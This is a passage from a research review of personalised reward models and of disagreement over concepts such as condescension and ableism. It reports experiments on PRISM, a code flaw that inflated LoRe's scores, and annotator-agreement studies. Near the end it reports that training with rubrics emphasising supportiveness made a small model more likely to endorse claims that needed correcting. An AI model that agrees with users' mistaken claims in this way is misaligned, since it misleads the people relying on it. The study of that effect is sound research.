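The first experiment used 60 invented users who liked and disliked different properties and who all judged the same pool of replies. Users disagreed about which reply was better in 37% of the pairs. A single direction for everyone predicted 52.2% of the choices, barely better than chance, while a user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Averaged over four versions of the experiment, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

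They then planted a preference in PRISM. The existing reward model represents each reply as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The researchers chose one direction in this space, removed the real differences between chosen and rejected replies along it, and inserted artificial ones, so that one group of users preferred replies further along the direction and another group preferred replies less far along it. Accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it, and the program assigned 99% of users to the right group. The program had only 15 pairs per user, so PRISM contains enough data to reveal a preference of this kind.

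However, the planted preference was very strong. Two real replies typically differ along a random direction by about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the total distance between them. The planted difference was half the typical total distance, about 32 times as much. The only other strength the researchers tried was eight times stronger. These results rule out the possibility that the program missed strong, simple disagreements, but it could have missed a faint preference.

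Both tests also defined the preferences in terms of the numbers the reward model computes, so they can't show whether those numbers capture what real people disagree about.

### The fault in LoRe's code

LoRe's published results suggested that personal weights help a great deal, but Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error when they reran the released code. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the model with added brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the chosen reply from its layout alone. The held-out data had the same error, so testing on new pairs did not expose it. With both replies formatted the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

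Bose and colleagues originally reported 71.0% for LoRe on PRISM and 62.5% for a single reward model. They told Eldagla and colleagues in private correspondence that the fault had affected these figures. The fault may not explain the whole gap, because it isn't clear why the published figures were so far below 98% or why the single model didn't benefit from the layout too.

The PRISM results from other teams that tested LoRe suggest that their tests didn't have the fault, which reusing the code could have introduced. The table gives accuracy averaged over people inside and outside the training data.

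| Study | Single reward model | LoRe | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5% | 71.0% | LoRe |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

If the layout had revealed the answers in the two later studies, some methods would probably have scored well above 65%. But LoRe did no better than the single model in either study. This is only indirect evidence about how the teams prepared their data, but there is no good reason to dismiss their results because of the flaw in LoRe.

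Both teams' own methods still beat the single model, by 0.5 and 1.7 points. These gains may come from better shared components rather than from personal weights, because neither evaluation replaces one user's weights with another's. Lee and colleagues report that their lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when they had only one comparison from each new user. One comparison reveals very little about a person, which suggests that much of this lead came from the shared part of the model.

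### Personal differences that leave choices unchanged

PRISM's participants do differ in lasting ways, though some of the differences have no effect on which reply they prefer. One person may give nearly every reply between 60 and 80 points, while another uses the whole slider. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting two numbers to each person's ratings:

predicted rating = slope × reward + offset

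An estimate based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls it towards the population average. The person's own estimate receives the weight

variance between people / (variance between people + variance of the estimate)

If slopes have a variance of 1 across people and the estimate of Ana's slope has a variance of 3, her own estimate gets a weight of one quarter and the population average gets three quarters.

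Across 1,394 participants, this reduced the typical error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Fitting each person separately, without the pull towards the average, reduced it by 7.0%. Age, gender, region, education, political views and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences between people.

The share of correctly predicted choices stayed at 68.3%, because adding an offset and multiplying by a positive slope can't change which of two replies scores higher. Most of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer carried information about the replies. It came from knowing how high a person's ratings usually are, which helps predict a rating but doesn't help an assistant choose what to write.

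### Replies written for one user

Personal information should matter more when the replies differ in how well they suit a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses replies written to differ in this way. It has 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the person asking wanted from an answer. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that met these wishes and one that avoided them. Human raters scored how well each reply met the wishes, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

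Without any information about the user, the best model picked the right reply in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Personal information could help most in the remaining quarter of cases. The 76% score may overstate the model's accuracy, since the model was again Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the replies it was judging.

The researchers also trained several personalised reward models. Variational preference learning and GPO beat a single reward model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society questions, but did slightly worse on arts. PAL was at chance throughout. These gains are much larger than those on PRISM, but the users never chose between the replies. The two replies in each pair also differ sharply in whether they meet a user's stated wishes, while ordinary replies to the same question may hardly differ in this respect. The dataset has only one question per user, so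 it can't be used to test whether weights learned from a person's earlier choices would predict her later ones.

### A live test with returning participants

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked PRISM's participants to try assistants trained on their own earlier ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 people from 52 countries returned. Each of them talked to four assistants without knowing which was which:

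- a generic model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model, fine-tuned on all participants' preferences together
- the same model, fine-tuned with a personal code for each participant
- a model that received a written description of the participant in its prompt

The personal code is closely related to personal weights, because the program builds it as a weighted mixture of components that all users share. The table shows how often participants preferred each assistant's first reply and how they rated whole conversations with it compared with the generic model.

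| Assistant | First reply preferred | Rating compared with generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Everyone's preferences together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's preferences together produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal code added another 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain. But when participants ranked the four assistants after full conversations, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant. Participants were willing to pay 43 cents a week more for the assistant with a personal code than for the generic one, and 33 cents more for the one trained on everyone's preferences.

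Giving the assistant the written description worked worse than giving it no personal information, mainly because the description led to shorter replies. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that a participant would pick it by 1.57. The assistant with a personal code kept some of its advantage over the generic model after the researchers adjusted for length.

This is better evidence than the earlier live tests of FSPO and PReF, which didn't include a comparison with a model trained on everyone's preferences. It still doesn't show how much of the 1.5-point benefit is personal, because nobody talked to an assistant with another participant's code, and adding the codes also changed how the researchers trained the rest of the model. The two-year gap probably isn't why the benefit was small, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote in 2023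 still applied.

### Why personal weights add so little

Four explanations fit the small or absent gains, and they predict different results in further experiments.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People's choices contain little lasting disagreement | Two people who judge the same replies disagree hardly more often than one person who judges them twice |
| Each person made too few comparisons | The personal part starts to help as people make more comparisons |
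| The model represents replies in the wrong way | The same comparisons reveal personal preferences once the model represents replies differently |
| Preferences depend on the topic | A person's weights for one topic predict her other choices on that topic, but not on different ones |

People's choices can differ because their tastes are stable but different, or because each person is inconsistent. Suppose ten people choose between the same two replies and split six to four. If six would always choose reply A and four would always choose reply B, a personalised model could be right every time, while a single model for everyone would be right 60% of the time. If each person instead has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, no model can do better than 60%. Distinguishing the two cases requires asking the same people again.

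There is evidence both that people answer inconsistently and that their preferences differ. In the live test by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the four assistants and also ranked them, but their ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite in only 69% of cases, so people are inconsistent even within a session. Zhang and colleagues, however, found wide differences in values within all five countries they surveyed when the replies covered those values. In the original PRISM study, Kirk and colleagues also found that people's preferences still differed when they had asked practically the same question, such as "Does God exist?" Researchers could use the 2,582 shared sets of replies in Community Alignment to measure how much people disagree, but they would have to ask some of those people again to find out how much of the disagreement lasts.

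A shortage of comparisons would explain why adapting to a new person did worst with five or ten pairs. The loss shrank with more data, which fits this explanation, but there was still no gain at 50 pairs, or for people with 250. In the planted test, 15 pairs were enough for strong preferences, so a shortage could obscure only weaker or more complicated ones. Cai and colleagues' method had a slightly larger advantage on the Reddit summaries, where it learned from at least 100 comparisons per training user, than on PRISM. This only mildly supports the explanation, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

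The choice of representation deserves more scrutiny. Reward Basis Decomposition reads its components from a frozen reward model trained to score replies in general. Such a model may have discarded the properties on which people differ. Barreto and colleagues ran into this problem when they refitted the last layer of a single reward model, even though their simulated users did disagree. Lee and colleagues trained their whole language model on PRISM, and Kirk and colleagues also fine-tuned theirs. Both found small gains from personalization, as this explanation predicts. Testing it properly would require training the whole model and then setting the personal deviations to zero.

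If a person's preferences depend on the topic, a single set of weights can hide this by averaging across topics. A program that pools Ana's choices about emails and medical questions may conclude that she hardly cares about brevity. In PRISM, the ranking of the models changed with the topic. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in conversations where people could choose any subject, and the reverse was true of Claude 2. These results are averages over many people, so they show that topics matter but not that their effect differs from person to person.

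A single model can learn such averages because its input includes the question. It can also learn some differences between people, since people with different interests ask different questions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this is one way training on everyone's preferences may already serve individuals. If so, personal weights have less left to explain, and could explain it only if they varied with the topic. The small lead of P-GenRM, which writes new criteria for every request, fits this explanation, but its developers did not compare it with a version that kept the same criteria for all of a person's requests.

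## When people mean different things by the same concept

Suppose Ana has taught a chat assistant what condescension is, and Ben disagrees with her about what counts as condescending. Collecting more of Ben's choices will only help the assistant estimate more precisely how much weight to give Ana's concept, which is the wrong one for Ben.

Ana and Dan can measure how far the mug is from the laptop's screen and from its open keys, and agree on the numbers, but they may still disagree about which distance matters and how short is "too close to the laptop". No instrument measures condescension, so researchers have to work out from people's judgements alone whether those people are judging the same thing.

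### Two definitions of condescension

Research on detecting condescending language automatically goes back largely to two datasets, which define it differently. Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, describe a clash over status: the speaker presumes to rank above the listener, and the listener thinks this is wrong. They collected exchanges from the discussion site Reddit in which a reply quotes part of a comment and mentions condescension. Crowd workers labelled almost 5,000 of them, with an agreement of 0.59 on a scale called kappa:

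kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

However, the workers judged only whether the reply accused the comment's author of condescension. In one training example, a user wrote "Once you've been here a while, you'll understand", and another user complained about the insult. The correct answer was yes, even for a worker who found the remark harmless. Recognising an accusation is probably easier than agreeing on whether it is fair.

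*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) defines language in news stories as patronising or condescending if it shows a superior attitude towards people or depicts them with pity, often with good intentions. Openly hostile language doesn't count. The paper's seven categories include shallow solutions, such as spending one night in a sleeping bag to combat homelessness, and "the poorer, the merrier", which covers claims that hardship makes people better or happier. Two expert annotators read more than 10,600 paragraphs about groups such as refugees and disabled people and labelled each one condescending, borderline or neither.

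They gave the same label to 86% of the paragraphs, but kappa was only 0.41. Most paragraphs were plainly not condescending, so two people handing out labels at random in the same proportions would already have agreed on about 77%:

(0.863 − 0.768) / (1 − 0.768) = 0.41

Kappa rose to 0.61 when the researchers left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline. Removing difficult cases raises agreement on almost any task, so the increase doesn't prove that the annotators disagreed only about the threshold for condescension. For 590 paragraphs, one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none, which is a lot given that the final dataset contains only 995 condescending paragraphs.

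The 2020 definition is still in use. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) takes its English examples from the same dataset and adds posts from two Chinese websites. A program trained on the English examples learns how journalists patronise groups of people, which may not be what a user means when she calls a chat assistant's reply condescending.

### Threshold, cues and standing

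Suppose three replies score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for condescension, and Ana and Ben both rank them in that order. Ana calls anything above 0.4 condescending and Ben anything above 0.7, so they disagree about the second reply because their thresholds differ. If the assistant has stored the graded score, and Ben's dislike grows steadily with it, he can reuse Ana's concept with a new weight. If it has stored only Ana's yes-or-no label, the second and third replies both score 1, and no weight can express that Ben minds the third but not the second. He then needs a new threshold as well, but that is a single number and easy to learn.

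People can also disagree about which *cues* count toward a concept. Ana finds it condescending when a reply explains a basic term she never asked about, while Ben finds praise such as "Well done for asking" condescending. Ben therefore picks a reply that only explains over one that only praises. The program scores both replies with Ana's concept and rates the explanation as more condescending, so it infers that Ben likes condescension and gives him more needless explanations.

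Personal weights work again if the program splits the concept into "unrequested explanation" and "praise". Ana's weights might then be −2 and 0, and Ben's 0 and −2. But people also have to agree on what the narrower concepts mean. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues had annotators mark their seven categories of condescension in paragraphs that contained it. Agreement ranged from 0.48 for speaking with authority on a group's behalf to 0.67 for "the poorer, the merrier".

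The third kind of disagreement concerns the speaker's *standing*. Wang and Potts note that a remark can be friendly between friends but highly condescending from a customer to a store clerk. A concept scored from the words alone gives both the same score, and changing the concept's weight can't separate them, just as no fixed weight could reproduce Cara's choices with a full and an empty mug. The concept needs the relationship as an input. Surrounding text can only partly substitute for it. A classifier that was also given the earlier part of the comment was slightly better at finding the remarks that drew accusations, scoring 0.68 instead of 0.65 on a standard measure.

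A contradiction between known concepts can reveal that an input is missing. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and expects every step towards the North Pole to lead away from the South Pole. When the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, because the traveller's picture of the world lacks the concept of depth. In the same way, friendliness and condescension usually pull in opposite directions, but a speaker who presumes a higher status may show more of both. The test looks for a direction C inside a model that doesn't fit the relation between two known concepts, A and B:

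sign of (A's relation to B) ≠ sign of (A's relation to C × B's relation to C)

Here friendliness and condescension are negatively related, but presumed status is positively related to both, so the signs differ. The test detects a missing concept only if it causes a contradiction, and it can't identify which concept is missing. In simulations of the traveller's problem, the test distinguished a round Earth from a flat one only when the researchers measured these relations by their effect on the model's predictions.

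### Disabled people and AI models

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate social media comments from 1 to 10 for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The researchers had collected 175 comments that they considered ableist and 25 that they did not. Many of the ableist comments were patronising rather than hostile.

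| Who rated | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

For both kinds of comment, Claude's average scores were more than a point higher than disabled people's, and Gemini's were lower. A developer couldn't correct the models just by shifting their scores, because the gaps on some individual comments were much larger than the gaps between the averages. For example, disabled people gave a comment pointing out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur 1.33 for ableism. Claude gave it 6.6, perhaps because it put more weight on the word than on how the writer used it.

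The participants and models also rated toxicity, meaning how rude or disrespectful a comment was. GPT-4's average toxicity rating for the ableist comments was within a point of disabled people's average, but it gave 3.80 to a comment telling someone that "autism makes you smart", while disabled people gave it 9.67. Each comment received only six or seven ratings from disabled people on average, so the largest gaps are probably partly due to chance. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may rate comments differently.

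Llama began many of its explanations by calling a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending" or suggesting that it might be well-intentioned, and it treated good intentions as a cue in the speaker's favour. One participant objected that the comment "IS condescending, not potentially", and that a remark can be ableist whatever the speaker intended.

### Disagreement within a group

Disabled people's higher ratings are a reason to ask the people a remark is about, but those people may disagree with one another. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 people from seven disability groups read a short story about someone with their own disability and said which sentences were ableist.

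For *AUTALIC* (2024), Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues trained nine annotators, at least three of them neurodivergent, to label 2,400 Reddit sentences about autism. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. Six to nine annotators from each of three communities read 100 posts containing a slur against their community and answered seven questions about each post, such as whether the slur was used in a derogatory way. The table shows annotator agreement in each study, measured on kappa or a similar scale.

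| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People with reduced mobility (lowest of seven groups) | Ableism in a story | 0.18 |
| People with intellectual or learning disabilities (highest of seven groups) | Ableism in a story | 0.40 |
| Trained annotators | Anti-autistic language | 0.25 |
| Black annotators | Posts with a reclaimed slur | 0.06 |
| LGBTQIA+ annotators | Posts with a reclaimed slur | 0.15 |
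| Women | Posts with a reclaimed slur | 0.21 |

Participants in the first study by Smith and colleagues disagreed about what was ableist, even though all of them had accepted the researchers' definition of ableism, at least somewhat, and had previous training or coursework on disability or diversity. One sentence described a blind character feeling "a sense of accomplishment" at the smell of fresh coffee. A third of participants considered it ableist, for reasons such as excessive praise for an everyday act. An assistant that used the majority's judgment for every blind user would misjudge this sentence for many of them.

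Background knowledge can also change which cues people see. Chance and colleagues describe a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment". One annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, another thought it was nonsense, and they gave it opposite labels. The annotators also judged each post twice, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. For two of the three slurs, they tended to flag fewer posts as hate speech when the author belonged to the group. But even with membership fixed, agreement on what to flag was only 0.18 for members and 0.15 for outsiders, so the author's membership explains only part of the disagreement.

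These samples are too small to show how much people within each community disagree. The researchers also recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the annotators shared a professional field as well as a group, and they still disagreed.

Annotators can disagree even when they share a concept. One reason is that a person's judgement can shift over time. Rizvi and colleagues let their annotators change earlier labels as their understanding of ableism developed. Annotators who finished soon after the training session agreed more with the others, which suggests that some of the shared understanding came from the session and faded. Another reason is that annotators may not know who is speaking. Terms that rank autistic people by how well they "function" can be demeaning, but an autistic person may use them when asking for advice. When annotators couldn't tell who was writing, the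 researchers classed such sentences as not ableist to avoid censoring autistic people.

Written reasons can show whether a disagreement comes from more than carelessness. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026) collected replies from six language models to 1,623 questions on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three native Arabic speakers, usually from different regions, rated each reply's cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5 and gave a written reason for each rating. Overall agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each of the 50 most disputed replies received both a 1 and a 5.

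The ratings are extreme partly because the replies were chosen for being the most disputed, but in almost every case the people who gave the 1 and the 5 both had a coherent reason. Most often, they disagreed about whether a reply should take a clear Arab-Islamic position or give an even-handed account. Ratings of 1, 5 and 5 average 3.67, which matches nobody's opinion. Knowing that a user is a native Arabic speaker would not reveal which kind of reply they wanted.

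The same explanations suggest how to split the concept. Gemini 3.1 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic speakers, had almost identical average ratings of 3.84 and 3.83. Of the explanations for Gemini's low ratings, 28% mentioned a secular or Western framing and only 6% mentioned errors of fact or scripture. For Fanar, the figures were 6% and 29%. Cultural appropriateness therefore seems to combine at least two narrower concepts, stance and accuracy, and each user could have their own weights for the two.

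Knowing a person's group is a poor substitute for knowing what they mean by a concept, although it may still provide a first guess. Of the twelve people who taught a robot how heat and sharpness should affect distance, only about half shared the most common pattern.

### Concepts made by language models

A developer could avoid disagreements between human teachers by having a language model supply the examples. For a concept such as repetition, the model writes pairs of replies, one highly repetitive and one not. A second model turns each reply into a list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for the non-repetitive replies from the average for the repetitive ones gives a direction that represents the concept. A new reply scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

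Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same prompts to write examples for six concepts. They compared the resulting directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. To measure chance variation, they split each model's examples in half and compared the directions from the two halves.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models | Cosine between halves, first model | Cosine between halves, second model |
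|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The mean cosine between the models was 0.67, compared with about 0.95 between halves. Repetition lowered the mean, which was 0.85 for the other five concepts. The two models' directions for repetition had a negative cosine, so a reply that moved up one scale would tend to move down the other. Both models had written correct examples, but their examples may have differed in something besides repetition, such as length or tone, which the subtraction would also have included in the direction.

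The choice of model can therefore change a conclusion about what people value. Eldagla and colleagues found that the population direction in their data appeared to favour diversity when compared with the concept from one model's examples, but not with the concept from the other's. They recommend either naming the model that wrote the examples or averaging over several models. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one model, but it doesn't bring the concept closer to what Ana means.

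### Testing whether two people share a concept

Before Ben reuses Ana's concept of condescension, both of them can judge the same set of replies. These have to be difficult, because most random replies would be plainly harmless, and Ana and Ben would agree on them whatever they meant by the word, just as the two annotators of news stories agreed on 86% of paragraphs. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) investigates whether an item's text is enough to predict how widely people's ratings of it will vary. A reliable way to predict this would help a developer choose the replies most likely to reveal a difference in what Ana and Ben mean.

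Ben should also answer before he sees Ana's answers. In their second study, Smith and colleagues showed disabled participants ready-made annotations of the stories, with explanations. One set came from GPT-4o, and the researchers had compiled the other from disabled people's comments. Participants agreed with both sets 72% of the time, and more preferred GPT-4o's (44% against 23%). Yet people who had annotated the same stories independently had agreed poorly with each other. People evidently accept many well-explained labels they would not have chosen themselves, so asking Ben whether Ana's concept looks right would overstate how similar their concepts are.

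Asking the question in different forms can help identify the kind of disagreement. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), Rizvi had annotators label anti-autistic language by rating sentences on a fixed scale, answering a series of questions about each one, and putting them in order. They then repeated these tasks as a group and simplified the labelling scheme. If Ana and Ben put replies in the same order but disagree about which are condescending, they differ only in their threshold. If their orders differ, they probably rely on different cues, and questions about each cue can show which ones. To test for standing, a developer can attribute the same sentence to a friend, a stranger and an expert, and see whether this changes one person's judgment but not the other's.

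Some replies should come up again a few days later, to show how consistent each person is. A correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 takes this into account:

corrected correlation = correlation between Ana and Ben / √(Ana's correlation with herself × Ben's correlation with himself)

Suppose two people's scores for a concept have a correlation of 0.6. If one person's scores correlate at 0.65 with their own repeat scores and the other's at 0.6, the correlation between the two people, corrected for this inconsistency, is 0.96, so they may well share the concept but apply it inconsistently. If those self-correlations are instead 0.95 and 0.9, the corrected correlation is only 0.65, and they probably mean different things.

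The test also needs enough questions. Suppose two people who share the concept agree on 90% of difficult comparisons, and two who don't share it agree on 60%. If a developer requires at least 15 matching answers out of 20, 1% of the pairs who share the concept will fail, and 13% of those who don't will pass. Requiring at least 31 out of 40 reduces both error rates to 2% or less.

When people fail the test, discussing the disputed cases may be enough. For *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers judged whether adjectives in 550 biomedical passages were promotional. They disagreed on 119, and discussion resolved most of these, but not some uses of words such as "emerging" and "latest". However, people can agree on a label out of politeness, or to finish the job, without changing what they mean by the concept. Ana and Ben should therefore judge some new replies separately after talking.

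Forty comparisons are not many fewer than the 50 that worked well for teaching a robot one person's correction to a concept. So testing saves work mainly when the concept took a lot of effort to teach or when many people might reuse it, since Ana has to answer only once. If Ben fails the test, his answers are still useful as the first examples for teaching his own concept.

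## How one group's concepts come to be applied to everyone

Ana and Ben can compare what they mean by "condescending" because they know whose concept the assistant is using. Most people who use a chat assistant don't know who supplied its concepts. One group's idea of what is rude, harmful or helpful can end up applying to all of them, without anyone intending it, when a developer combines labels, recruits raters, sets a default or gives a concept a familiar name.

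### Majority labels

To create training data, developers often ask several people to label each item and keep the most common answer. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model trained on those answers learns the view of the largest group. Keeping every label doesn't solve the problem, because a model that gives one answer per item still makes the fewest errors by giving the largest group's answer.

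Suppose 30% of possible raters find a reply condescending and 70% don't. With one rater, the label will be "condescending" 30% of the time. With a majority vote of three raters, this falls to 22%, and with eleven raters to 8%. Hiring more raters from the same population makes the labels more consistent but almost removes the minority's view from them.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies this problem in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified their choice. They disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, nobody chose "normal", so the crowdworkers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

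The marked words suggest that these annotators had noticed the same things. Among pairs who chose different labels for such a post, 58% had marked sets of words that overlapped by at least half, and some had marked exactly the same words. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who disagreed (0.59) and pairs who agreed (0.57). This fits a difference in thresholds, like the one between Ana and Ben. However, even a careless annotator might mark the right word when a post contains a slur, because slurs are obvious. The study had only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it can't separate lasting differences in values from mistakes.

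Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned the share of annotators who chose each label. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately, and its final prediction was the average of these.

| Result | Majority label | Label shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
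| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Gap between them, in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Match with a minority annotator on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The accuracy gap between agreed and disputed posts widened, mostly with the third model, while agreement with minority annotators stayed at about 30%. Lower accuracy on disputed posts isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that predicts the minority's label is scored as wrong. But the third model predicted the minority's label hardly more often than the first. Because averaging had recombined the views it had learned separately, it lost accuracy without representing the minority any better.

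The third model's advantage was that it was less confident when it was wrong, so a platform could use its confidence to send doubtful posts to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest rating harm from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between "hateful" and "offensive", which would let each community set its own threshold. They suspect that reward models for chat assistants have the same problem with majority labels, but they tested only one dataset and one type of model.

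### A preference outside the shared components

In reward models with shared components, the raters also determine which properties the model can represent. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) used the phrase "tyranny of the crowdworker" for the usual practice, in which feedback typically came from fewer than 100 people who followed a developer's guidelines. Some newer datasets, such as Community Alignment, draw on thousands of people.

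The choice of dataset can even reverse what a model learns. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured whether people favoured replies that agreed with the user. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply more often, by 23.4 percentage points. Raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their instructions and replies, so the choice of raters may explain only part of the difference.

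A small example shows how a component can go missing. Elena's weights are 0.6 for brevity, 0 for formality and 0.8 for replies that draw on her religious faith. Among 100 raters, five share her weights. The other 95 don't care about faith. They care equally about brevity and formality, though some want more of each and others want less. Each rater's squared weights add up to one.

Suppose a program can use only two components and keeps the properties with the largest total squared weights. The totals are 49.3 for brevity, 47.5 for formality and 3.2 for faith, so it drops faith. Under this rule, faith would be included only if at least 44 of the 100 raters shared Elena's weights. Real programs can blend several properties into one component, which makes the cut-off less sharp, but explaining the choices of 95 people still improves their fit more than explaining those of five.

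When Elena starts using the assistant, the program can adjust only her weights on brevity and formality. Her true reward direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the closest direction it can produce is (1, 0, 0). The cosine between them is

(0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 0) / (1 × 1) = 0.6

To turn this into a rate of agreement, let d be the list of differences between two replies in brevity, formality and faith. Elena prefers the first reply if her direction multiplied by d is positive, and the model picks it if the model's direction multiplied by d is positive. They disagree when d lies in the wedge between these two conditions. If the differences are spread evenly in all directions, the wedge's share of all pairs is the angle between the two reward directions divided by 180°:

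agreement = 1 − arccos(cosine) / 180°

A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53.1°, so the model's choice matches Elena's on 70.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten thousand more comparisons would narrow the uncertainty around her estimated weights of 1 and 0, but agreement would stay at 70.5%. The calculation assumes that she always picks the reply with the higher reward. If she sometimes picks the other one by mistake, agreement will be lower.

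A test can easily miss this problem. The model will agree with Elena on about 90% of pairs if replies typically differ a quarter as much in faith as in brevity, but on only 61% if they differ twice as much in faith as in brevity. A developer who tests the model on replies that are nearly all secular may therefore conclude that it serves Elena well. Test replies could easily be this secular, because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested seldom expressed traditional values unprompted.

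### Defaults and familiar names

People can also get someone else's preferences because the model knows little about them. Suppose the default weight on closeness to the laptop is −2, which suits Ana, and Ben's first few choices suggest −0.2. If the program gives his own estimate a quarter of the influence and the default three quarters, it will use

0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × (−2) = −1.55

Once Ben's estimate counts for three quarters, the weight becomes −0.65. More data therefore reduces Ben's problem but not Elena's. But Ben has to answer questions that Ana can skip, because the default already fits her. Borrowing from similar users, as P-GenRM does with its user prototypes, gives the program more defaults to choose from but still leaves out anyone who resembles none of them.

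A familiar name can make the problem harder to notice. Suppose the assistant has a setting called "less condescending" that uses Ana's concept, which covers unrequested explanations. Ben, who finds praise condescending, turns it up and gets fewer explanations but just as much praise. He may think the setting doesn't work, even though it works as Ana intended.

Something similar happens in moderation. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators' judgements of posts containing reclaimed slurs with scores from Perspective API, an automated moderation tool. For two of the three slurs, the scores matched the annotators' judgements better when the annotators assumed an outsider had written the post. Perspective API can therefore score a Black or gay user's post as if an outsider had written it, and people can't tell this from the term "hate speech".

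When language models turn a value into a rubric, the value's name can also mislead the developer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that might lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They trained a small language model with rubrics that emphasised these values and with others that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values increased by 2.95 percentage points how often the model endorsed claims that needed correcting or qualifying. The effect was modest, and the researchers had selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, so a developer can't predict the result from a value's pleasant name.

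### Recruiting more widely and redefining concepts

Recruiting raters from the groups a system affects can bring in concepts that others would miss, but it can be slow. Chance and colleagues kept their sign-up survey open from October 2024 to April 2025 and offered $45 for the task. Of the 54 people who responded, 21 completed the task.

Labelling abuse directed at one's own community can also be distressing. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that developers should at least offer fair pay, content warnings and mental-health support, and let people opt in. Members of a community also often disagree, and the new raters' views may be lost again if the developer takes a majority vote or gives the model too few components.

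Elena could instead teach the assistant the missing concept, faith. Combined with brevity and formality, it would let the model represent her reward exactly. This works even if she teaches a mixture of formality and faith, because the program can subtract the extra formality by adjusting the weight on formality. But if only a tenth of what she teaches concerns faith, the program has to give the mixture a weight of 8 to reach her weight of 0.8 on faith, which also multiplies any errors in the concept by eight.

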